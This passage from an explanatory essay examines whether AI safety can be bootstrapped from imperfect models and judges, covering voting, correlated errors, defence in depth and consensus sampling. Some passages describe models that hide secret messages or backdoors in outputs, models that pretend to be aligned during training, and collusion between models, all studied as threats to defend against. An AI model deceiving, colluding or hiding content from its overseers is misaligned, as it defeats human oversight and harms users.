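# Can safety be bootstrapped from imperfect components when safety has no agreed definition?

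## What it means to build safety without a definition of it

In AI safety, bootstrapping means building a safer or better-tested AI system from imperfect or untested components. A component may be a model, a person, a test or an instrument. Engineers have built reliable machines from unreliable parts since the early days of computing, and researchers now attempt something similar with language models, for instance by having several models vote on an answer or by using today's models to train and examine the next ones. The early computer engineers knew what a correct output looked like, but AI researchers have no agreed safety criterion, meaning a standard that everyone accepts for deciding whether an output or a system counts as safe.

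Suppose a developer has three language models and does not know how much to trust any of them. A user writes that she has had a cough for three weeks and asks what to take. One model recommends tea with honey, another gives the name and dose of a cough medicine, and the third declines to answer and tells her to see a doctor. The developer asks reviewers to mark the unsafe answers. One reviewer marks the tea, because it is medical advice from a machine and three weeks is a long time to cough. Another finds the tea harmless but objects to the refusal, because it leaves a worried person with nothing. A third accepts everything except the dose. The developer could take a majority vote, but it is hard to say what the result would establish.

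Real reviewers disagree in much this way. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. In one, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and college-educated raters labelled the answer unsafe while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Language models also disagree as reviewers. When five models labelled replies about drugs and weapons, every pair disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the samples.

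Some disagreement between judges about what is safe is noise, and some is not. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six model judges the same answers to questions that called for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or for automated decisions about people. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the answers unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. Its verdicts on the same material matched across six languages only about 80 per cent of the time, so it was partly inconsistent. But a thoughtful person could hold the position it gave as its reason, and a more capable judge might too. The six judges were closer together on violent content.

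### Combining and iterating

The developer can combine the three models or iterate on them. To combine them, the developer leaves each model unchanged, sends them all the same request and applies a rule to their answers. The rule may be a majority vote, or a filter that discards any answer another model flags. It may also allow abstention, which means returning no output when the models do not agree enough. To iterate, the developer uses one model to make or check the next. For example, the answers that reviewers passed become training data for a fourth model, which then labels answers for a fifth.

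Combining components helps with mistakes they make separately, but not with correlated errors, which they make on the same cases more often than expected by chance. If all three models learned the same wrong dose from the same web pages, the vote unanimously returns that dose. A vote also can't return an answer that none of the models gave.

Iteration can improve the components themselves, since each round may produce a better one than the last. But later models also learn the reviewers' blind spots as though they were part of the task, and after a few rounds nobody is comparing the results with the original labels. The lack of a definition also does more harm in iteration than in combination. Combining components requires applying a criterion only once, to the final output, while iterating builds a criterion into every successor, and its meaning can shift a little each time. Many schemes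 do both, for example when a panel of models votes on the training labels for the next model.

### How unsettled the criterion is

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field, and describes three conceptions of it. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception narrows this to disasters from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. Researchers often profess the broad view but act on a narrower one, treating work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal even though it fits their stated definition of AI safety.

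Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception on two grounds. The first is that it explains why projects as different as anomaly detection and the philosophy of power-seeking agents belong together. The second is that a community that ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction should reduce more harm than one that rules some projects out in advance. The second ground is nearly true by definition, and a defender of the Catastrophic Conception could answer that real communities do not rank projects so cleanly, and that a narrow focus stops today's harms from crowding out work on rare disasters. The dispute matters less for bootstrapping than it seems, because the Safety Conception defines what the field is about without specifying which outputs are unsafe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that work in the field mostly assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that somebody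 with enough information could tell whether it had occurred.

Safety engineers do have a standard definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context based on its current values, so what counts as safe depends on that judgment. The IEC, one of the two bodies behind the guide, instructs readers in a vocabulary entry to define intolerable risk case by case. The guide also advises against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds no information, and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

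This works well enough once someone has set a limit on acceptable risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) write that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. They argue that no legislature or international body has agreed on a comparable figure for AI, and that AI companies have set their own instead.

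A numerical threshold may not be enough either. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example of a numerical criterion: a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An inspector can test for that because the car has a known job in known surroundings. General-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their risks intractable to evaluate. She also rejects calling a system safe because it does what its makers intend, since a system can do harm by meeting its specification exactly.

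Without an agreed definition of safety, developers use benchmarks, which are sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is a measurable proxy for the safety property people care about, and construct validity is the question of whether that proxy is defensible. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and judged the safety construct under-specified. Only 38 per cent of the benchmarks grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative, but the true share could be well above 38 per cent and still be a minority.

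Yu and colleagues describe the usual structure of a safety benchmark as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Designers turn an abstract idea of harm into a set of prompts, then turn the model's replies into a number, and either step can make that number a less valid measure of harm. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm prompts and 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic ones, which are similar rates. But when they multiplied the failure rates by how often real users send each kind of prompt, the hateful and toxic category had roughly six times the exposure of the self-harm category.

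More precision alone would not fix this. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Reviewers would then agree on every case but learn nothing about safety. They distinguish the background concept, the broad and often conflicting cluster of meanings people attach to a word like "safety", from a systematized concept, which is one of those meanings stated exactly. Someone has to choose which meaning to use, and more test data will not remove the need for that choice.

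### Three ways a definition can be missing

"Nobody can define safety" covers at least three situations, and a method that copes with one of them may be no use in another.

There may be a definite set of unsafe outputs even though nobody can write it down or recognise every member. Similarly, a program can have a security hole that lets an outsider read the payroll even if no reviewer ever finds it. Chouldechova and colleagues treat attacks on chatbots this way, positing an oracle, an ideal judge that is right about every response, and regarding the actual judge, human or model, as an imperfect substitute.

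The definition may instead be contested. Several precise definitions compete, and a reasonable person could accept any of these "admissible" definitions. A vague boundary produces the same situation, since it can be drawn precisely in more than one place. Some of the raters Oesterling and colleagues studied marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a user's offensive or false statement. Experts labeled such replies safe. The written policy did not clearly cover the case, so neither side had misread it.

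The definition may also be undecided until some procedure settles it, just as there is no fact about what a speed limit is before a council sets it. ISO/IEC's tolerable risk is partly like this, because a society that has never considered a risk has not accepted any level of it. A vote on the criterion would then create it, whereas a vote on an unlisted definition only estimates one that already exists.

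The difference changes what "error" means. If the definition is unlisted, a component errs when it departs from the truth, and it makes sense to ask whether two components err together. If the definition is contested, the same answer may be an error under one admissible definition and correct under another, so errors are correlated only relative to a definition. If the matter is undecided, a component cannot yet be wrong about the criterion, although a procedure for choosing one can still be unfair or badly informed.

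Actual disagreements mix these together. Oesterling and colleagues sort theirs into misunderstandings of the task (some raters judged the user's message instead of the reply), ambiguous policy, and differences in values. They object that the usual majority vote treats all three alike, and they admit that the last two are hard to separate, since clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values. Disagreements that seem to come from a vague boundary can also include simple mistakes. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examines 33 responses on which a human rater and an automated judge disagreed. The human had labelled 22 of them "safe help", and the judge had labelled 15 of those as compliance with the request. Rechecking those 15 against the rubric showed that seven contained no visible limit on the help, which counts against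 the human's label, while five declined part of the request and offered an alternative, which counts against the judge's.

### Safer without safe

The lack of a definition is less of a problem for comparing two things than for classifying either one. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, notes that "tall" is vague but "taller" is not. Nobody can say exactly what height makes a person tall, but a difference of five millimetres is enough to make one person taller than another. Kennedy describes a rule, proposed by Hans Kamp in 1975, under which Kim is taller than Lee if every acceptable way of making "tall" precise that counts Lee as tall also counts Kim as tall, and at least one counts Kim as tall but not Lee.

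The same kind of rule works for safety. Let r(A, d) be the rate at which system A gives unsafe outputs according to definition d. Then A is safer than B if r(A, d) is no higher than r(B, d) for every admissible d, and lower for at least one. Nobody has to pick the right definition or put the definitions on a common scale.

Kennedy limits his claim to words with a single dimension and is less sure about words like "good". Safety is like "good" in having several dimensions. Two admissible definitions of safety can therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders, which cannot happen when two people are ranked by a one-dimensional word like "tall". The invented figures below compare a system already in use with two candidates to replace it.

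| What counts as unsafe (answers per 1,000 requests) | Present system | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help with serious violence | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Medical, legal or financial advice with no referral to a professional | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Changing the subject when a user makes a false or hateful claim | 60 | 55 | 40 |

Both candidates are safer than the present system, whichever row is taken as the measure of safety. X and Y cannot be ranked, because X does better on violence and Y does better on the other two rows. Adding up the columns favours Y, but this gives every failing equal weight. Anyone who thinks help with violence is more than eleven times as bad as the other failings will prefer X.

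The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has defended rankings with gaps like this one. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. X and Y are both maximal, but neither is optimal. Sen holds that choosing either is perfectly reasonable, while keeping the present system is not. His historical example is slavery, which Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree to abolish without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like. He also separates tentative gaps, which more information or reflection might close, from assertive ones, which remain when the reasoning is finished. Better testing can close a gap that comes from an unlisted definition, but it may not help with one that comes from a contested definition.

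The rule is demanding. If two systems were equally likely to win on each definition, independently, one of them would win on all three definitions a quarter of the time, and on all of ten definitions only about once in 500 comparisons. Admissible definitions overlap, so one system should win on all of them more often than that in practice. The ranking also depends on who draws up the list of definitions. A system that refuses every request scores close to zero on most lists of harms. If the list also includes helpfulness, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues' six criteria do, that system no longer ranks above a useful one.

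Each row also needs a valid measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing attack success rates that measure different things, which they liken to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. If one judge with one blind spot fills in all three rows, agreement across them is weaker evidence than it looks. A safer system may also not be safe enough to release. Helping with violence in four answers out of a thousand may still be intolerable, and comparing the system with a worse one cannot show whether it is.

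Anyone trying to build safety out of imperfect parts therefore has to answer three questions. The first is what stands in for the missing definition, which might be a vote, a benchmark score, a person's judgement or agreement among the components. The second is what must be true of the components for the substitute to work, for instance that most of them are right, or that they do not all go wrong on the same cases. The third is how a failure would be detected. If the three models in the cough example all gave the same wrong dose, and every reviewer passed it, the votes would look normal, and the developer would need evidence from outside the scheme, such as a pharmacist's complaint, to discover the error.

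## Majority voting, from noisy circuits to groups of language models

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published a method for using majority voting to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail. In a long computation, a small chance of error at each step can build up until the output barely depends on the input. Animal brains manage long computations with noisy parts, which encouraged von Neumann to think that a machine could too. Sun (2025) works through the majority-voting argument in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* and extends it to larger votes.

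The wires in such a machine carry bits, each 0 or 1. To protect one bit, the engineer builds three copies of the circuit that computes it and connects their outputs to a majority gate, which outputs the value that at least two of its three inputs carry. Suppose that each copy gives the wrong bit with probability e, independently of the other two, and that the gate never fails. The vote is wrong if exactly two copies err, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) because there are three ways to choose the pair, or if all three err, which has probability e³. The total probability of a wrong vote is therefore 3e² − 2e³.

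If each copy errs 1% of the time, the vote errs about 0.03% of the time. If each copy errs 10% of the time, the vote errs 2.8% of the time. At an error rate of 50%, the vote is no better than a single copy, and above that it is worse. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern for juries in the eighteenth century, and his theorem also requires a standard of correctness independent of the jurors' opinions.

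### When the vote can fail too

The engineer has to build the majority gate from unreliable parts as well. Let g be the probability that the gate outputs the opposite of what it should. The result is then wrong if the inputs are bad and the gate works, or if the inputs are good and the gate fails, which gives an error of

g + (1 − 2g)(3e² − 2e³).

The output can't be more reliable than the gate. If the gate errs 1 per cent of the time (g = 0.01), three copies that each err 10 per cent of the time give an output that errs 3.7 per cent of the time. Feeding three of these voted circuits into another such gate lowers the error to 1.4 per cent. With more rounds, the error levels off just above 1 per cent, while each round triples the number of circuits.

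Voting is worth doing only if the result errs less often than a single copy. Subtracting e from the formula above leaves an expression that factors into

(1 − 2e) × [(1 − 2g)(e² − e) + g].

For copies that are right more often than not, the first factor is positive, so the vote helps only where the bracket is negative. The term e² − e never falls below −1/4, so the bracket can be negative only if g < (1 − 2g)/4, which means g < 1/6. If a three-input majority gate fails one time in six or more, its output is less reliable than any such copy, and repeated voting drives the output towards a coin toss. Even a gate below this threshold, failing 10 per cent of the time, improves only on copies that err between about 15 and 50 per cent of the time, and it can't bring their error rate below about 15 per cent.

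Larger gates tolerate more noise. Sun's formula implies that a five-input majority gate can help as long as it fails less than about 23 per cent of the time, and this threshold approaches one half as the number of inputs grows. William Evans and Leonard Schulman proved that no design can make large computations reliable using three-input gates that each fail more than about 21 per cent of the time.

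Counting the votes of language models can go wrong, just as a majority gate in a noisy circuit can. If one model recommends tea with honey for a cough and another recommends a warm drink, a person or a model has to decide whether those are votes for the same answer. That decision will sometimes be wrong, and adding more voters does not correct for it.

All of this arithmetic assumes that each wire has a correct value, determined by the function the engineer specified, and e is the chance that the wire carries the other value. Without a specified function, neither e nor the threshold has any meaning.

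### A million steps without an error

Language models make errors at a steady rate, much like von Neumann's parts, and a model that errs on one step in a hundred will probably fail early in any long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to overcome this problem on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models working alone could handle five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

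Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call, so no call had to process the long history of earlier moves.

For every move, the program collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability p³/(p³ + (1 − p)³). Suppose the model is wrong on one move in a thousand. A single reply per move would produce about a thousand wrong moves over the whole puzzle, and an ordinary majority of three would still produce about three. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to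 about one in a billion per move, so the whole solution is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

These figures assume that wrong replies occur independently, and Meyerson and colleagues tested this assumption. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. The program finished the full million-move puzzle without a mistake, but a few positions were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The program also threw away any reply that was very long or badly formatted, since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such replies. This made little difference to the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

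Each step had a checkable answer because the supplied strategy allows exactly one move from each position. The program could therefore compare replies character by character, without a fallible judge to decide which ones matched. The voting didn't use the correct answers, but Meyerson and colleagues used them to measure the model's error rate on a sample of moves, which they used to choose the three-vote lead, and to confirm afterwards that every move was right. A developer who wanted to vote on whether a reply is safe could do none of this without first defining safety.

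The vote also protected only the execution of the strategy, and it would have carried out a bad strategy just as faithfully. Meyerson and colleagues leave devising plans to future work, but they suggest that splitting tasks this finely could make AI systems safer, because a model with one narrow job is easier to confine and audit. This works for harms that are visible in a single step. But a request for the price of a chemical may be harmless by itself and still belong to a harmful plan, and voters who each see one step can't detect that plan.

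### Voters who fail together

Suppose that with probability c all the voters share one fate, so that they are all right or all wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. Three voters then give the wrong answer with probability

c·e + (1 − c)(3e² − 2e³).

With e = 0.1 and c = 0.5, this comes to 0.064, compared with 0.028 for independent voters. Adding voters shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the error never falls below 0.05. The table gives the vote's error when each voter errs 10 per cent of the time.

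| Chance that all voters share one fate | 3 voters | 15 voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

If voters err independently, going from three to fifteen cuts the majority's error rate almost a thousandfold. If they act as a single voter even a tenth of the time, the same increase cuts it only by a factor of three or four, and adding more voters after that barely helps.

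In this simple model, c is also the correlation between any two voters' errors, but in general a correlation does not determine how accurate a vote will be. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that if voters are independent apart from some shared circumstance, such as the question in front of them, then as voters are added, the vote's error rate approaches the probability of circumstances in which the typical voter is wrong more often than right. If correlation never makes the typical voter wrong more often than right, the error rate falls more slowly as voters are added but still approaches zero.

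Two invented groups of voters show the difference. In both, a voter errs on 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions overall, and the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.14. Voters in the first group err 5 per cent of the time on half the questions and 35 per cent on the other half, so a large enough majority vote gets every question right. Voters in the second group err 60 per cent of the time on one question in eight and about 14 per cent on the rest, so a large majority vote gets one question in eight wrong. A developer who measured only the average error and the correlation could not tell the groups apart.

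### How alike the mistakes of language models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same option when both were wrong. The average was about 60 per cent on the first set, where random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time, and 42 per cent on the second, where they would have matched 13 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

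Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In the same study, nine models acting as judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

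Some of this convergence may come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a larger share of accurate models' recorded errors. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so two of them may be wrong together less often than two weak models, even if their remaining mistakes are more alike. Kim and Goel's results are better evidence of what happens when a vote fails than of how often it will fail.

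*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect on an actual vote, using a legal benchmark of 305 multiple-choice questions and 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

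Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75 per cent, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone without an answer key, who can't tell which model is best, would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The weaker models' votes also counted as much as the stronger ones', which limits a vote's accuracy even when errors are uncorrelated. But shared errors did greatly reduce the vote's accuracy. If 15 models with the same average accuracy had erred independently, a majority of them would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

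At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so anyone who could recognise the right answer would nearly always have found it among the models' answers. A good check can improve accuracy far more than extra votes. In one of Aksu's examples, a test passes 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so each pass quadruples the odds that an answer is right. If the model is right 55 per cent of the time, an answer that passes all five of five such tests is 99.9 per cent likely to be right, while voting needs around 1,400 samples to reach that level. This works only if the tests err independently and there is a right answer to detect.

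Programs are easier to check than legal answers, and software engineers have long tried to make them more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in an experiment that independently written versions often fail on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with language models as the programmers, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, and simulated votes among the rest. A single program passed every test 88 per cent of the time, and a group of five passed 91 per cent of the time. This improvement was 44 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all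 five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24 per cent. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

In this experiment the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found. But the studies measure different things. In this one, two programs count as failing together if they fail the same test, even if their wrong outputs differ. Nogueira and colleagues also used only 12 models and left out very easy and very hard problems. The claim that errors converge as models improve has good support for multiple-choice questions, but may not hold for other kinds of work.

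Numerical estimates let researchers separate the shared part of an error from the rest. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 fairly small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities and collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Each answer's error combines the model's average error on that question with the answer's scatter around that average. Combining many answers from one model removes only the scatter. The average error per question made up about 91 per cent of the variance, so a team of thirty copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7 per cent. If the models had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

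Using different models helped a little. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams of identical copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The average errors of two different models had a correlation of about 0.83. Questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate that number, and measures less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. The models were weak at this task. The best came within about a factor of three of the true value on only a third of the questions.

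*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.77, for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This figure should be read with some caution because it counts the difference between the forecast and the outcome as error. If two sensible forecasters each give a 30 per cent chance to an event that then happens, both will have an error of 0.7 even though neither made a mistake.

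### Shared weak points and voters who confer

Developers also combine safety techniques, an approach engineers call defence in depth. A nuclear plant has several layers of protection so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025) apply this to AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection. Between these extremes, a small correlation does more harm than it would in a vote. If the ten techniques all fail or all work together just 1 per cent of the time, and are otherwise independent, the chance that all fail is about one in a thousand, ten million times higher than under full independence.

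Dung and Mai examined which of seven general conditions would cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned during training, and collusion between models. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels all fit easily into current practice, but they had nearly the same weak points. Six of the seven could fail if a model behaved well in training and then generalised dangerously.

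The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements, and they call it exploratory. In one place it conflicts with their text, where they write that iterated amplification, which builds a stronger system by splitting tasks among weaker ones, may be prone to deception and collusion. The table marks it as safe from both. Two techniques that share a weak point also won't necessarily fail at the same time, since one may be far more robust than the other. But the comparison gives developers a reason to add a technique with different weak points, even one that is less reliable by itself.

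Voters that start out independent can also become dependent by seeing each other's answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič let their models see one another's estimates and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93 per cent, but the shared error on each question hardly changed. Anyone who took the narrower spread as a sign of accuracy would have become much too confident. If a developer wants agreement between voters to count as evidence, the voters should answer before seeing each other's answers.

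### Voting without a correct answer

Even when there is no correct answer, voting makes the answers vary less around whatever the voters have in common. Whether that makes the system safer depends on the definition of safety.

Suppose that a model refuses to answer a question about a cough 70 per cent of the time and otherwise gives sensible advice, and that separate runs are independent. Majority voting makes the refusals more frequent, raising the rate to 78 per cent with three runs and 95 per cent with fifteen. The vote of fifteen therefore cuts the rate of unsafe answers from 30 per cent to 5 if a machine should never give medical advice, but raises it from 70 per cent to 95 if it is unsafe to leave a worried person without help. Both definitions are admissible, and a safer system must do at least as well on every admissible definition, so the vote has not made the system safer.

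A wrong dose is different, because any reasonable definition counts it as unsafe. If each run independently gives a wrong dose 10 per cent of the time, a vote of three reduces that to 2.8 per cent under any of those definitions. Voting can therefore make a system safer without anyone choosing a definition, as long as the voters are usually right on each kind of request under every admissible definition and their errors are mostly independent. The developer still needs some reason other than the votes themselves to believe that both conditions hold.

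A split vote does help identify hard cases. In the Towers of Hanoi run, the hardest positions stood out because they needed many rounds of voting. A developer can use this by having the system return no answer when the votes split. This would stop a dose that only one of three models recommends, but not one that all three recommend. Consensus sampling develops the idea into a formal guarantee.

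## Consensus sampling: one guarantee for every definition of an unsafe output

A majority vote uses only the answers that the models give, but a language model also assigns a probability to every answer it could have given, including one that another model wrote. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use these probabilities to combine models when some of them may be unsafe or even malicious. Their algorithm returns an answer only if enough of the models were reasonably likely to produce it, and otherwise abstains. They prove a limit on its risk that holds no matter which outputs count as unsafe.

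Consensus sampling is designed for harms that nobody can see in the output. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security hole in a long program, and cryptographers have proved that no inspection can reliably find some of these, even with help from a superintelligent AI. Comparing how likely different models are to produce the same output can still reveal them, because a model that hides a message in a picture is far more likely to produce that exact picture than an ordinary model is. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, pointed out that people can't check one another this way, since nobody can say how likely they were to draw a particular picture of a cat.

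The algorithm also discards a brilliant answer if only one model could have given it. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because that model may be the malicious one. Their example is a random-number generator that the American standards agency NIST adopted when it looked like the most elegant design available. Years later it turned out to contain a backdoor that the National Security Agency had put there.

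### The copyright method it grew from

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes a method meant to keep a model from reproducing the copyrighted works it was trained on. The method splits the training data into two halves, with each work in only one, and trains a separate model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models has never seen it and could reproduce it only by accident. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it, scaled up so that the probabilities of all outputs sum to one.

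Suppose each model has memorised a different poem, recites it half the time, and otherwise behaves exactly like the other model. Each poem then has probability one half under one model and zero under the other. The smaller probability is zero, so the combined model never recites either poem. Its other outputs keep their relative frequencies.

Real models differ in more than their memorised poems, and the strength of the protection depends on their overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. It ranges from 0 for models that never give the same output to 1 for identical models. Vyas and colleagues prove that the combined model is at most 1/overlap times as likely to copy a work as the model that never saw it.

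Nobody can compute the smaller probability for every possible text, a difficulty that *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) also raises. Vyas and colleagues therefore describe a second version that draws one output at a time and decides whether to keep it. They tested it on small images, after adding enough copies of two pictures to make up about 2 per cent of the training set. It rejected 3.5 per cent of the model's images, and none of the 2,000 images they then sampled was a copy of either picture.

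The developer does not have to list the copyrighted works or define copying, but the protection applies to one prompt at a time. A user who pastes in a poem and asks for it back will get it, even if the model never trained on the poem. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet Vyas and colleagues' formal standard and still enable verbatim copying. It also finds that the standard gives no guarantee against a user who sends many prompts.

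Vyas and colleagues split the data so that, for each work, one of the two models was not trained on it. Kalai and colleagues have to assume that some of the models are safe, because nobody can split the data to ensure that, for each possible harm, one model is free of it.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

The developer has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The developer also chooses R, the maximum number of attempts. For each request, the algorithm works as follows:

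1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
3. Return the answer with a probability equal to that ratio.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

The ratio is 1 when all the models give the answer the same probability. It is close to 0 when the answer is likely under only a few models, so that the s smallest probabilities are all tiny. Setting s = 1 lets any single model veto an answer. Setting s = k removes the veto, so the algorithm returns the first answer it draws.

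Let U be any set of unsafe outputs, and call the probability that a model's output falls in U its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that

risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The proof is short. For an answer y, write m(y) for the average of all k probabilities and g(y) for the average of the s smallest. One round draws y with probability m(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/m(y), so it returns y with probability

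m(y) × g(y)/m(y) = g(y).

The large probability that a rogue model may give to y cancels out. Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is at most R × g(y), so the chance of returning something unsafe is at most R times the sum of g(y) over all y in U. Now take the s models with the lowest risk on U. For every y, the average of their probabilities is at least g(y), because g(y) is the average of the s smallest probabilities given to y. Adding this up over U shows that the sum of g(y) is at most their average risk. The chance of returning something unsafe is therefore at most R times that average risk, which proves the theorem.

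The set U appears in the proof but not in the algorithm, so a single run satisfies the inequality for every U, including sets nobody has thought of yet. If people disagree about which outputs are unsafe, the theorem applies to each of their definitions separately.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer in the cough example has three models, assumes two are safe, and allows four rounds (k = 3, s = 2, R = 4). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that there are only three possible answers: a recommends tea with honey, b declines to help and mentions a doctor, and u gives a dangerous dose of a medicine.

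| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (tea) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.367 | 68% |
| b (refusal) | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.297 | 66% |
| u (dangerous dose) | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.337 | 1.5% |

Model 3 always gives the dangerous dose. The algorithm draws that answer about a third of the time but almost always rejects it, because the other two models hardly ever give it. The averages of the two smallest probabilities for each answer add up to 0.45, which is the chance that a round returns an answer. The algorithm therefore abstains with probability 0.55⁴, or about 9 per cent.

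If u is the unsafe output, the risk is about 0.010. The two safest models have risks of 0 and 0.01, which average 0.005, so the theorem's limit is 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. Picking one of the models at random would give a risk of 0.34.

With a single round, the risk would be 0.005, but the system would abstain 55 per cent of the time. With ten rounds, it would almost never abstain, and the risk would be 0.011. The actual risk levels off as R grows, although the theorem's upper bound keeps rising. If a round returns an answer with probability Z, the risk never exceeds 1/Z times the average risk of the safest s models. Here 1/Z is about 2.2.

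The next table applies other definitions of an unsafe output to the same system.

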